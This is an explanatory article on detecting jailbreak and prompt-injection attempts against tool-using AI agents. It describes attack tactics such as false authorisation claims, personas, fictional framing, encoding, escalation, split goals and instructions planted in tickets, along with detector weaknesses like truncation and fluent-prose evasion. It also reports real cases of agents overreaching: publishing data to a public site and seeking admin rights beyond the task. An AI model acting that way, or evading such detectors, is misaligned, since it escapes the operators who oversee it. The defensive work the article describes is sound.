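# Detecting jailbreak attempts against AI agents in production

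## What a jailbreak attempt against an agent is

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. When the system is a chatbot, the result is text it should not have written. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools (searches, code, databases, messages) over many steps, so jailbreaking one can also result in a deleted table or a sent email. A jailbreak attempt is an input or series of inputs meant to cause a jailbreak, whether or not it works. Detectors look for failed attempts too, because a user can try again after the model refuses.

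The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, made by the system's main user, that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines jailbreaks more broadly as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards". Neither definition requires that any harm follow. The Anthropic post describes a jailbreak that, by the company's account, led to little harm. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, but it opened up only routine defensive security work that weaker models could do as well. A jailbreak's severity depends on how much it unlocks, up to the universal kind that opens a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and can be judged only after someone has noticed the attempt.

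"Forbidden" covers two sorts of rule, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a customer presses a service agent to explain the company's internal pricing algorithm, which the company has told the agent to keep confidential, though an internal auditor might legitimately ask the same question. In the second, a researcher asks a biology agent how to weaponise anthrax, which no context makes acceptable. The paper calls the first case direct prompt injection and reserves "jailbreaking" for the second, and *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes the same distinction. For someone running a detector, both are jailbreak attempts, because in each a logged-in user is pushing against a rule set by someone above them. The difference mostly affects who is in a position to notice the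 attempt.

### An agent session, and where a detector can sit

In this example, the staff of an invented company use an operations agent with three tools: a database client, a ticketing system and a shell (a command line on the company's servers). The agent handles 20,000 sessions a day. We assume that 10 of them contain a jailbreak attempt, though a real company would not know this number. The daily volume is realistic, since Snowflake, a data-platform company, runs a detector over about 18,000 sessions of its own internal agents every day.

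A session starts with the system prompt, instructions that describe the agent's job and limits and come before all other text. The operator, the company that deploys the agent, writes them. In the example, they let the agent read customer records to resolve a ticket but not export them. An employee then asks why last night's billing job failed. The model first responds with a tool call, a database query, which the surrounding software runs. The software adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model makes another call, perhaps to the shell. This loop continues until the model answers the employee, and it often also has effects outside the conversation, such as a restarted job or a closed ticket. The ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results is called the trajectory. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, each action is sampled from the model given the user's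 prompt, the trajectory so far and whatever the agent keeps in memory between sessions.

Much of the trouble with this loop arises because, as NIST points out, data and instructions do not reach a language model through separate channels. The operator's rules, the employee's question and a stranger's comment on a ticket all arrive as text in the same context, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the comment only as information.

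A detector can run at several stages of a jailbreak attempt. At later stages it has more evidence, but it can prevent less of the attack.

| Point in the session | What the detector has to score | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| User turn, before the model reads it | The request and earlier turns | The whole exchange |
| Tool result, before the model reads it | Text from files, pages, tickets | The agent's reaction to planted instructions |
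| Tool call, before it runs | A concrete action, next to the request behind it | The effect on the world |
| Response, before the user receives it | The finished output | Disclosure to the user |
| Trajectory, after the session | Everything that happened | Nothing in this session, only later ones |
| Many sessions together | Patterns across time and accounts | Later sessions |

A detector at one of the first four points can be a runtime filter, which blocks, stops or reroutes an exchange (one user input together with the model's response) while it happens. For example, when Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 block a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, receives it instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has detectors at two of these points. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one scans each tool result before the agent reads it and attaches a warning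 if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, while the other judges riskier tool calls before they run. Snowflake's detector examines whole trajectories, because Snowflake argues that checks on single prompts or actions miss dangers that build up over many steps.

### Four causes behind one alert

An alert is a detector's mark, or several joined together, sent to a person or an automated reviewer for a decision. Suppose the invented company receives the same alert on four different days, each time because the agent tried to copy the customer table to an address outside the company's network. The tool call is identical in all four cases.

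On the first day, an employee asked for the export and the agent refused, citing its instructions. The employee then falsely claimed that the head of security had approved an emergency exception, and kept pressing until the agent went ahead. This is a jailbreak attempt. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, lists false authorization, urgency, exception claims and operational pressure as the cues of this type, and notes that the user doesn't have to tell the agent to disregard any rule. A detector that searches for commands to ignore instructions would miss this attempt.

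On the second day, the employee asked only for a summary of open tickets, but an outsider had filed one of those tickets and included text directing the agent to send the table away. This is a prompt injection, meaning that someone other than the user planted instructions in material the agent reads. The employee did nothing wrong and may well be the victim, as NIST notes is often the case. Siu and colleagues offer a usable test, which is met when the instruction that caused the action both came from an unauthenticated source and led to an action that does not serve the user's task. If a user tells a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F also comes from an unauthenticated source, but the agent should follow it because it serves the user's task.

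The employee on the third day was about to leave for a competitor and asked for the export in plain words. In this version, no rule covered exports, so the agent complied. This is misuse without a jailbreak. *AgentSafeEvo* puts it in a separate class, in which tools carry out a user's harmful aim without any injection or false information. The fault is in the permissions, and a jailbreak detector that doesn't flag the request has not malfunctioned, because the employee did not try to get around a rule.

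No attacker was involved on the fourth day. The employee had asked for a backup before maintenance, the internal store rejected the upload, and the agent chose a public file host instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar real case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked it. In another case from that post, an engineer wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. This kind of overreach can be hard to catch because the agent is pursuing what the user wanted and its action resembles sensible problem-solving that goes slightly too far.

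These cases are also common enough to clutter a queue. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged and had a model grade each for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% where the classifier approved actions. These percentages are rough because they are model-graded and the sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. The scale for how explicitly the user asked is still worth copying, because that is what separates the third day from the fourth.

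People use the terms for these cases inconsistently. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, published a post in March 2024 titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, because he kept seeing people use the first term for the second. The two are easy to confuse because a planted instruction may itself use jailbreak techniques to displace the system instructions, so the wording on the second day could match the wording on the first. The difference is who wrote it, but that can be hard to establish, since a thief with a stolen login passes every check that the real employee would pass. Snowflake groups the first and third days together as "user-directed misuse" and calls the fourth "agent overreach". That grouping may be good enough for deciding whom to call, but it is too coarse for judging a jailbreak detector, because it counts as misses cases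 where no rule stood in the user's way.

### What the provider and the operator can each detect

An agent is usually the work of two companies. The model provider trains the model and serves it to many customers, and the operator builds the agent on that model and gives it tools.

The provider's advantage is that it sees activity across many operators. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists risks that no single interaction reveals, including people who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. One operator would see at most a fragment of this activity. The provider is also well placed to enforce rules that apply everywhere, such as the one on anthrax. It has far less of the information needed to enforce an operator's own rules, because it cannot know whether a person asking about pricing is a customer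 or an auditor.

Snowflake's trials suggest how much that context matters. Over three weeks the company ran its detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to test its systems by attacking them. The detector first found potentially risky activity for every participant, but it raised no alerts once it took the authorised scope of their testing into account. In a second trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace, which is a case of the fourth kind. The other two were false alarms even with context, raised on developers whose normal work resembled network enumeration (mapping the machines on a network). Three flags is a very small sample, however. Snowflake was also evaluating a product it is about to sell, and it doesn't report what share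 of known attacks the detector catches.

Even when the same company provides the agent and the model, a classifier may lack context about which systems belong to the user. Claude Code's classifier, for example, trusts only the code repository in which the user is working by default. Users have to list the other servers and services that count as their own.

How much a provider can detect depends on the contract as well as the technology. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and its existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately. In August 2026 the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert and investigates it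 from its own records, while OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity. Anthropic instead requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they want to use its strongest models, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Under OpenAI's system, an operator that keeps no usable logs may receive alerts that nobody can investigate.

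### The measures

A detector typically produces a score. The threshold is the score above which the detector acts, and a flag marks an exchange, trajectory or account that scored above it. Four quantities describe how well a detector performs.

- The base rate is the share of all traffic that consists of real attempts. In the invented company it is 10 sessions in 20,000, or one in 2,000.
- The detection rate is the share of real attempts that the detector flags. If it flags 8 of the 10, the detection rate is 80%.
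- The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary use that it flags, here out of the other 19,990 sessions.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real attempts.

Lowering the detection threshold catches more attempts but flags more ordinary work. Precision also depends on the base rate. When attempts are this rare, precision can be poor even if the detection rate and the false-positive rate both look excellent.

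Anthropic published error rates for the two-stage Claude Code classifier. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first flags, reduced the harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the dangerous actions missed to 17%, a detection rate of 83%. The dangerous actions were only 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task, so the detection rate is uncertain and doesn't directly measure how well the classifier catches jailbreaks.

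A reported percentage depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic counted single tool calls. If a session contains fifty calls that reach the classifier and its errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call gives that session about an 18% chance of at least one false block. Snowflake counts trajectories and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36 a day. We can't calculate precision or a detection rate from this flag rate without knowing how many flags were right and how many attempts went unnoticed.

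The four causes also complicate the count. If a jailbreak detector at the invented company flags the session with the poisoned ticket, the flag lowers the detector's precision because no user attempted a jailbreak, but a security team would still want the flag. The company has to decide how to label such sessions before it measures anything, or two people using the same logs will report different precision for the same detector.

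## Telling an attempt from ordinary use

A detector can use the wording of a message, how the conversation develops and what the agent does with its tools. If the operator controls the model, the detector can also use the model's internal activations. Almost every signal from these sources also appears in legitimate work, often from people such as security testers, clinicians and novelists. Designers therefore have to know which ordinary use resembles each signal, and what further evidence would distinguish an attempt from that use.

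### Wording

Role play is among the most common approaches in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques designed for detection. The user asks the model to act as someone supposedly exempt from the rules, such as a criminal or an unfiltered AI. A detector that searches for "act as" will catch many of these requests, but the phrase is also a standard way to assign a model an ordinary role. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) draws on a popular public collection of ordinary role prompts, such as requests for an English translator or a maths teacher. It found that these prompts can make a model easier or harder to jailbreak, and that neither the role nor the wording readily explains which. A detector therefore can't rank personas by how suspicious they sound. It is more useful to ignore the persona and check whether the operator's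 rules would allow the rest of the request.

Claims of authority are harder to judge because they can be lies, like the employee's invented emergency exception, or useful context, like a doctor mentioning her profession before asking about fatal doses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation, refusals of those prompts fell to 13.7%. One explanation Campbell and colleagues offer is that models have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks. The evidence is fairly thin, since the reported rates imply that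 only about one prompt in twenty contained a claim. The automatic count also overcounted refusals, labelling 50% of a sample of 200 responses as refusals where human readers labelled 35%.

Newer models don't handle claimed roles reliably either. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave models security tasks based on real software flaws. For 50 of the tasks, it added a sentence saying that the user was a student with a lab assignment, a member of a security team, a penetration tester (someone hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) or a researcher running a benchmark. Three of the five models barely changed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 complied with fewer safe requests, falling from 53.4% to as low as 37.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra complied with more of the risky ones. Settling a claim of authority requires a record that the user did not write, such as a staff directory,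 a professional register or a signed contract for the test.

Fictional framing places a forbidden request inside a story, but novelists also ask about poisonings and break-ins for their work. Models are inconsistent here too. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of real chat logs, includes a request for a gangster's speech, "a little more violent", that appears word for word in two conversations. The same model refused it in only one of them. The main thing to check is how much of the answer would work outside the story. A scene set in a server room needs tension and perhaps a plausible piece of equipment, but not working commands. If the user loses interest in the characters and keeps asking for the exact command, the story is probably a cover.

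Encoded or oddly spelled text can hide a request from a filter that matches words. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that malicious prompts often have unusual perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. But a lot of ordinary typing is improbable too. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, includes users who switch between languages and one who wanted the model to "make a ceer model paragraph". An operations agent will receive even stranger text, because logs and configuration files are full of encoded strings. The detector should decode what it can, score the result, and consider where the encoding came from. A developer who pastes an encoded string from a failed job has an obvious reason to, but few people have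 a work reason to encode their own plain-English request.

The last wording signal is talk about the model's own rules or instructions. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier work in which this self-reference, along with role-play framing, correlated strongly with jailbreak intent. But a user whose request has just failed may only want to know which rule applied. Developers who build detectors are a harder case because they paste known jailbreak prompts into an agent and ask it to turn them into tests, so their messages may match an attack word for word. The request around the pasted text and the agent's subsequent actions show whether the user supplied it as material or as an instruction. For example, there was no harm if the agent saved the prompt to a test file.

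### A detector built on wording alone

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well jailbreak attempts can be detected from wording in a narrow setting. They used 158 conversations, containing 2,302 student messages, from 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise interviewing a patient simulated by a language model. Two annotators labelled each message as a jailbreak or not, using a broad definition that covers unprofessional, irrelevant or unethical messages from students trying to steer the model off its task. Six annotators also rated every message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and how much it distracted from the consultation.

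An earlier study on the same platform fed such human ratings into a classifier, so people had to rate every new message. In the 2026 version, four small language models, each fine-tuned on one of the scales, predict the ratings from the text, and a simple classifier uses the four predictions to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. The researchers held out 11 conversations, with 281 messages, for the final test.

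The most accurate classifier on those messages was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It caught 50 of 61 attempts (82%) and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 ordinary messages, for a precision of 75% and a false-positive rate of about 8%. With human ratings in place of the predicted ones, it caught 55 attempts and wrongly flagged 14 messages. Total errors fell only from 28 to 20, so most of the errors come from the four features or the labels, and better automatic rating would not remove them.

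The classifiers' mistakes show the limits of the features. Several of them missed students who politely asked for answers they were supposed to work out themselves, because such messages are professional and medically relevant. They also missed an instruction to listen to the patient's forehead, which is nonsense but is worded like normal clinical language. The false flags included an unfinished sentence, a theatrical entrance into the consulting room and harmless replies such as "Good for you." Some labels were also doubtful. For example, annotators had marked as a jailbreak a question about whether the patient often felt disoriented.

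The numbers carry over poorly to other settings because the test covered only 11 conversations and more than a fifth of the messages were attempts. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, the random forest's precision was 91%. The published figures imply that about half the messages in those rounds were attempts and that the false-positive rate was about 9%. Precision seems to have dropped in the final test mainly because attempts were scarcer. At the invented company, where only 10 sessions in 20,000 contain an attempt, the same error rates applied to whole sessions would give roughly 1,500 false flags and eight correct ones a day.

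The features would also need to change. Medical relevance works as a signal because a student on 2-Sigma has one task, while staff bring an operations agent anything from a billing failure to a forgotten password. An operator could instead measure relevance to the agent's stated task, and the two-step design lets a reviewer see which rating caused a flag. The design would still tend to miss polite, on-topic requests for something forbidden, and many employees would probably phrase an attempt to get around an operator's rule that way.

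### Rewording after a refusal

A user who rewords a refused request may be probing for a version that works, but perhaps more often they think the model misunderstood. Kireyev provides the most direct evidence on what people do next, using two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Kireyev selected conversations whose first message scored at least slightly on OpenAI's moderation classifier and used a language model to sort the users' next messages into categories.

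Judging from the published counts, users sent another message in only about one in seven of the refused conversations, though someone who started a new conversation would count as having stopped. Of the non-empty follow-ups, 58.3% retried or rephrased the request, 8.1% complained without retrying, and 19.5% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics such as personas, manipulation or threats. After answers that were not refusals, 6.5% of follow-ups used those tactics.

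Jailbreak-style messages are thus about three times as common after a refusal, so it is reasonable for a detector to pay closer attention then. Rewording alone is much weaker evidence. Even when the model had not refused, users repeated or refined their request in 82.8% of follow-ups, because that is how people normally use a chatbot. The exact shares may not hold for a workplace agent. Kireyev warns that both collections attract enthusiasts and testers, and the classifying model may have counted some innocent role play as an attack.

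In the logs, users of GPT-3.5-turbo were unusually persistent. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. An empty message has no wording for a detector to score. The detector therefore has to consider the preceding refusal and how often the user repeats the behavior, because a single empty message could just as easily be an accident.

Chat logs don't record why someone rewords a request, but other studies suggest several innocent reasons. *WildChat* found that people often leave out what they mean and need more than one try. Refusals play a small part in rewording overall. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found them in about 2.5% of sampled LMSYS responses and under 1% of WildChat responses, with no meaningful difference between responses that drew negative feedback and those that drew positive feedback. In *Beyond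 the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about refusals during mental-health support, some people came to accept the refusal, some took the question to another chatbot, and some gave up.

Wrong refusals, which are common in security work, also give legitimate users a reason to reword a request. Five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every request to demonstrate a flaw, including 157 that the researchers classed as lower-risk. Nearly all of the closed models' refusals came from the providers' filters, so a defender who is refused has good reason to try different wording.

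When a user rewords a refused request, a reviewer can learn more from what changed than from the retry itself. A user who adds a missing detail or narrows the request is repairing a misunderstanding. If the request stays the same and only the excuse or the persona changes, the user is more likely to be trying to get around the rule. The reviewer should also check whether the operator's rules called for the first refusal.

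### Gradual escalation and split goals

Some attempts start with harmless questions and move towards a forbidden one over many turns. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) represented each conversation as a path through a space in which texts with similar meanings lie close together, and trained classifiers to predict from the path's shape whether an attack was under way. The classifiers were nearly perfect at first, but largely because the features included the number of turns. When the researchers removed that feature, a smaller but consistent signal remained. A detector that has learned to treat long conversations as attacks would flag users working through hard problems. Ordinary work can also escalate, as when a long debugging session moves from general questions to specific and powerful commands. To tell an attempt from ordinary use, a detector has to assess where the conversation is heading and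 whether each step follows from the user's task.

Other users divide a harmful goal into parts that look acceptable separately. Saebo and colleagues split each of their 430 tasks into three parts: explaining a flaw, writing a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and writing an exploit that uses the flaw to break in. Someone who maintains software may well need the explanation and the proof of concept to fix the flaw. An attacker can use them too, so three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how little work it would take to use it in an attack.

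The researchers then tested the ratings by asking two models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. Having one raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 at level 4, and from 14 to 17 out of 24 at level 3. The other model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, also gained at both levels. For a detector, this suggests adding up what the user already has from earlier steps and estimating how much is still missing. Even specialists find this hard to judge. When the researchers drew the line between levels 2 and 3, pairs of experts put the same request on different sides about one time in six.

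### Actions

Tool calls can provide firmer evidence than words, because software can check some rules about them definitively. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes the rules an authorisation system can check from the user intent it can only estimate, and argues that systems should label those estimates as estimates. Software can report a pass or a fail on whether an agent stayed within its budget, touched only permitted files and called only authorised tools. A permission check can therefore catch a jailbroken agent that tries to use a forbidden tool, even if the conversation looked innocent.

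A failed check doesn't show that the user attempted a jailbreak. The agent may have overreached on its own, as in the backup example, or followed instructions planted in a ticket. A check can also fail by accident. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes how an agent with permission to test certain systems can drift onto others, for example because a web address redirects or a domain name starts pointing to a different machine partway through the test. Or an employee may have changed teams recently and still have the wrong permissions on file. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to trace the call back through the trajectory and find out whether the user asked for it, a document contained it or the agent came up with it.

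Calls that are permitted but odd are weaker evidence still, as Snowflake's two false alarms showed.

### Two users, one port scan

A port scan checks which of a machine's numbered connection points accept connections. Defenders routinely run scans to find services that should be closed, and attackers run them to find a way in. Suppose the operator of the invented company's operations agent allows it to run scans only on behalf of people named in an open security test, and only on the machines that test covers.

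Two employees, Ines and Paul, send the agent the same message on the same afternoon. It asks the agent to scan ports 1 to 1024 on every machine in the billing network and says the sender is authorised to test the network. Ines is on the security team and is telling the truth. Paul works in accounts and copied the message from one of her tickets.

A detector that reads only the message must give Ines and Paul the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither. Suppose the company receives 40 such requests in a year, 38 from authorised testers and two from other people. If the detector flags them all, its precision is 5% and it flags every tester. If it flags none, it misses the two requests from other people. A better-trained classifier would face the same choice, because the text doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes Ines from Paul.

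The first thing to check is the user's role, which has to come from the login and the staff directory. The directory lists Ines as a security tester and Paul as an accountant, which makes her request more plausible than his. But role alone isn't enough to decide, since security staff don't have permission to scan everything and an accountant could be helping with a test.

The scope of an authorised test is more precise. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) includes an agent's instructions for an authorised test of a university's network, which show what a usable record might contain. They list the permitted address ranges, provide login details for use only within those ranges, and forbid the agent to test any other address or expose university data. The invented company's record would also need the testers' names, the dates, the permitted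 methods and the name of the person who approved the test. That approval should come from whoever is responsible for the billing network, who may not be the person running the test.

Software can use this record to check whether the test names the user, covers the machines, is still open and allows port scans. Ines passes every check, but Paul isn't named, so the agent should run her scan and refuse his. The decision doesn't depend on the sentence about authorisation. The same checks apply to what Ines does next. If her scan leads the agent to a payroll server outside the permitted range, the next call should fail, even though she has done nothing to suggest a jailbreak attempt.

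The record shows that the rules forbid Paul's scan, but not that he was trying to get around them. His accounting program may have failed to connect to the billing system, and he may have pasted in a ticket that seemed to describe the right check without thinking about its last sentence. The log of his activity can distinguish such a mistake from a jailbreak attempt. Suppose it shows that he asked for the scan in his own words twenty minutes earlier, the agent refused and explained the rule, and he then searched the tickets for an approved test and returned with Ines's wording. He would then have known the rule and made a false claim to get past it, which is a jailbreak attempt. If the session instead began with a connection error and ended when he accepted the refusal, a reviewer could close the case as a misunderstanding.

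Ines's history can also make a request look more suspicious. If someone has stolen her login, the only sign may be activity at an unusual hour from an unfamiliar device. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that AI developers reserve sensitive security help for authenticated researchers and continue to monitor how they use it, partly to detect stolen credentials. Someone who spreads requests over several accounts would leave even less evidence in any one account's history.

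Model providers use similar kinds of facts, but have access to different ones. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that its automated monitors for suspicious activity may affect legitimate developers and security professionals. For Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users wider access for defensive work, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. These checks could show the company's provider that Ines is a real security professional, but not whether her test covers the billing network this week, which only her employer knows.

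The table sets out the same comparison for each signal.

| Signal | Innocent lookalike | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model | A user who wants a translator or a maths teacher | Whether the rules allow the request without the persona |
| Claimed role or authority | A clinician or security tester giving honest context | A record the user did not write, such as a directory entry or test contract |
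| Fictional framing | A novelist writing a crime scene | Whether the answer would work outside the story |
| Encoded or oddly spelled text | Typos, mixed languages, strings copied from logs | What the text decodes to, and who encoded it |
| Talk about the model's rules | A user asking why a request failed, or a developer pasting test prompts | Whether the text is an instruction or material to work on |
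| Rewording after a refusal | A user correcting a misunderstanding or a wrong refusal | What changed between the versions, and whether the refusal was right |
| Gradual escalation | A long debugging session | Where the steps lead, and whether the task explains them |
| Harmful goal split into parts | A maintainer reproducing a flaw in order to fix it | What the parts add up to, and how much work remains |
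| Tool call outside the task or permissions | Agent overreach, a redirect, outdated permissions | Whether the user, a document or the agent itself was the source of the call |

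## Screening each exchange as it happens

A runtime filter has to score an exchange while the user waits. Real attempts are rare, so the delay, extra computing and occasional wrong refusals it causes fall almost entirely on people doing ordinary work. Detectors range from a text search that needs almost no computing to a second language model that needs as much as the one it protects. Different detectors miss different attacks, so the strongest published systems combine several.

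### Pattern rules and perplexity

A pattern rule searches the text for fixed words or phrases, such as the opening line of a well-known jailbreak prompt. The score is the number of matches, or just whether there was a match. Rules take very little compute, and anyone reviewing a flag can see which rule caused it. But Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that rules are brittle, because a user can reword the request, disguise it or spread it over several turns.

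Matching works better against prompts that people copy from the internet. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares each prompt with known attacks by meaning instead of exact wording. It caught every attack built on two fixed templates, but it also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, which the paper attributes mainly to cautious matching.

A perplexity filter needs no list of known attacks. It flags improbable text, because attack strings that a computer has optimised often look like gibberish. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities over the *n* tokens of a prompt:

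log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

The filter flags any prompt whose average exceeds a threshold. But a short attack in a long message can leave the average low. If a message has 180 ordinary tokens that average 3 on this scale and 20 random ones that average 10, the whole message scores only 3.7 and may well pass. Jain and colleagues therefore also scored the text in windows of ten tokens, and a window inside the random part would score about 10.

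Both versions caught nearly all the optimised strings in their main test, but they also flagged many ordinary instructions. Averaged over five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found a similar problem with a perplexity filter, which handled 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 98% for the guard model LlamaGuard.

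Perplexity filters have a more basic problem with attacks written in fluent prose. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested detectors on instructions planted in emails that a tool-using Gemini 1.5 retrieved. When set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the perplexity filter caught 69% to 75% of the attacks made of random tokens and none of those in natural language. Ordinary logs can look improbable too, so a perplexity score is better used to send text to another detector than to block it. Jain and colleagues suggest much the same.

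### Guard models and general models as judges

A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden. It typically produces a label, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as the score. Guard models vary widely in size. PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters (learned weights), while Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, according to *Exstill* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion at a time. It takes the policy as part of its prompt, so the invented company could write its own ban on customer exports into the policy without training a new model.

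The table gives published false-positive rates for several guard models. The rates for the general set of prompts come from *GuardrailAgent*, and those for OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to provoke wrong refusals, come from *HE-Guardrail* (2026). *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, and *TRACE* (2026) covers 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and responses.

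| Guard model | Harmless prompts in the test | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | General set | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard | General set | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | General set | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard | OR-Bench | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompts with three trigger words | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompts with three trigger words | 3.5% |
| Granite | Prompts with three trigger words | 10.6% |
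| PolyGuard-8B | Safe prompts in a benchmark for reasoning models | 9.1% |

The false positive rates depend heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. Llama Guard 4 flagged one in a thousand of the general prompts, but 3 of the roughly 113 prompts with three trigger words. Granite's rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. An operator should therefore measure false positives on its own traffic, where words like "kill", "inject" and "override" may be routine.

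A low false-positive rate can also mean that a detector rarely flags anything, including attacks. In the *HE-Guardrail* tests, Llama Guard flagged 1.83% of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other detectors flagged 0.06% and 0.17%. The paper attributes the lower rates to those detectors' more permissive rules and notes that Llama Guard rejected more attacks. *TRACE* is more useful here because it reports both kinds of error. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts while flagging 9.1% of the safe ones. *TRACE* also found that even strong guard models become unreliable at judging reasoning and responses when the attacker encrypts the instruction.

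A high score doesn't mean that a guard model is right. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) ran PromptGuard 2 on 19 bundles of files from attacks on agents. The model labelled every bundle harmless with a score of at least 0.991, although it flagged all three explicit jailbreak strings that the researchers used as a check. However, the researchers joined the files and cut the result off at 512 tokens, so some malicious instructions may never have reached the model. This could also happen in live use if a tool returns a long log and the operator doesn't split it into pieces short enough for the guard model to read.

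An operator can also prompt a general language model to act as the judge. The operator can then change the rules by editing the prompt, and a capable model can take more context into account. The main drawback is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the bill. The judge in their set-up at Google DeepMind also returned a verdict instead of a score, so there was no threshold to adjust.

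Kramár and colleagues used language models as judges to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 6.7% of the harmless security questions but missed 16.0% of the attack prompts. None of eight other versions of the judge's prompt performed significantly better.

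Judges can do much worse on material they were not prepared for. In Google's email tests, one judge flagged 31% of harmless emails in the version for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% in the version for Flash, probably because Google had fine-tuned it to detect unsafe content and the harmless sample consisted of spam. Asking Gemini to review its own exchange produced at most 2% false positives and caught at least 91% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Gemini 2.0, however, attacks adapted to that defence succeeded up to two-thirds of the time. In *SelfGrader* (2026), the paper's detector combined with a separate safety model flagged up to 96% of the harmless programming exercises in one benchmark.

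### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a token. The model has to compute these anyway in order to answer. For a single token, the simplest probe calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list with one learned weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then sums the results and adds *b* to get the logit. The logistic function σ turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1, with a logit of 0 giving 0.5.

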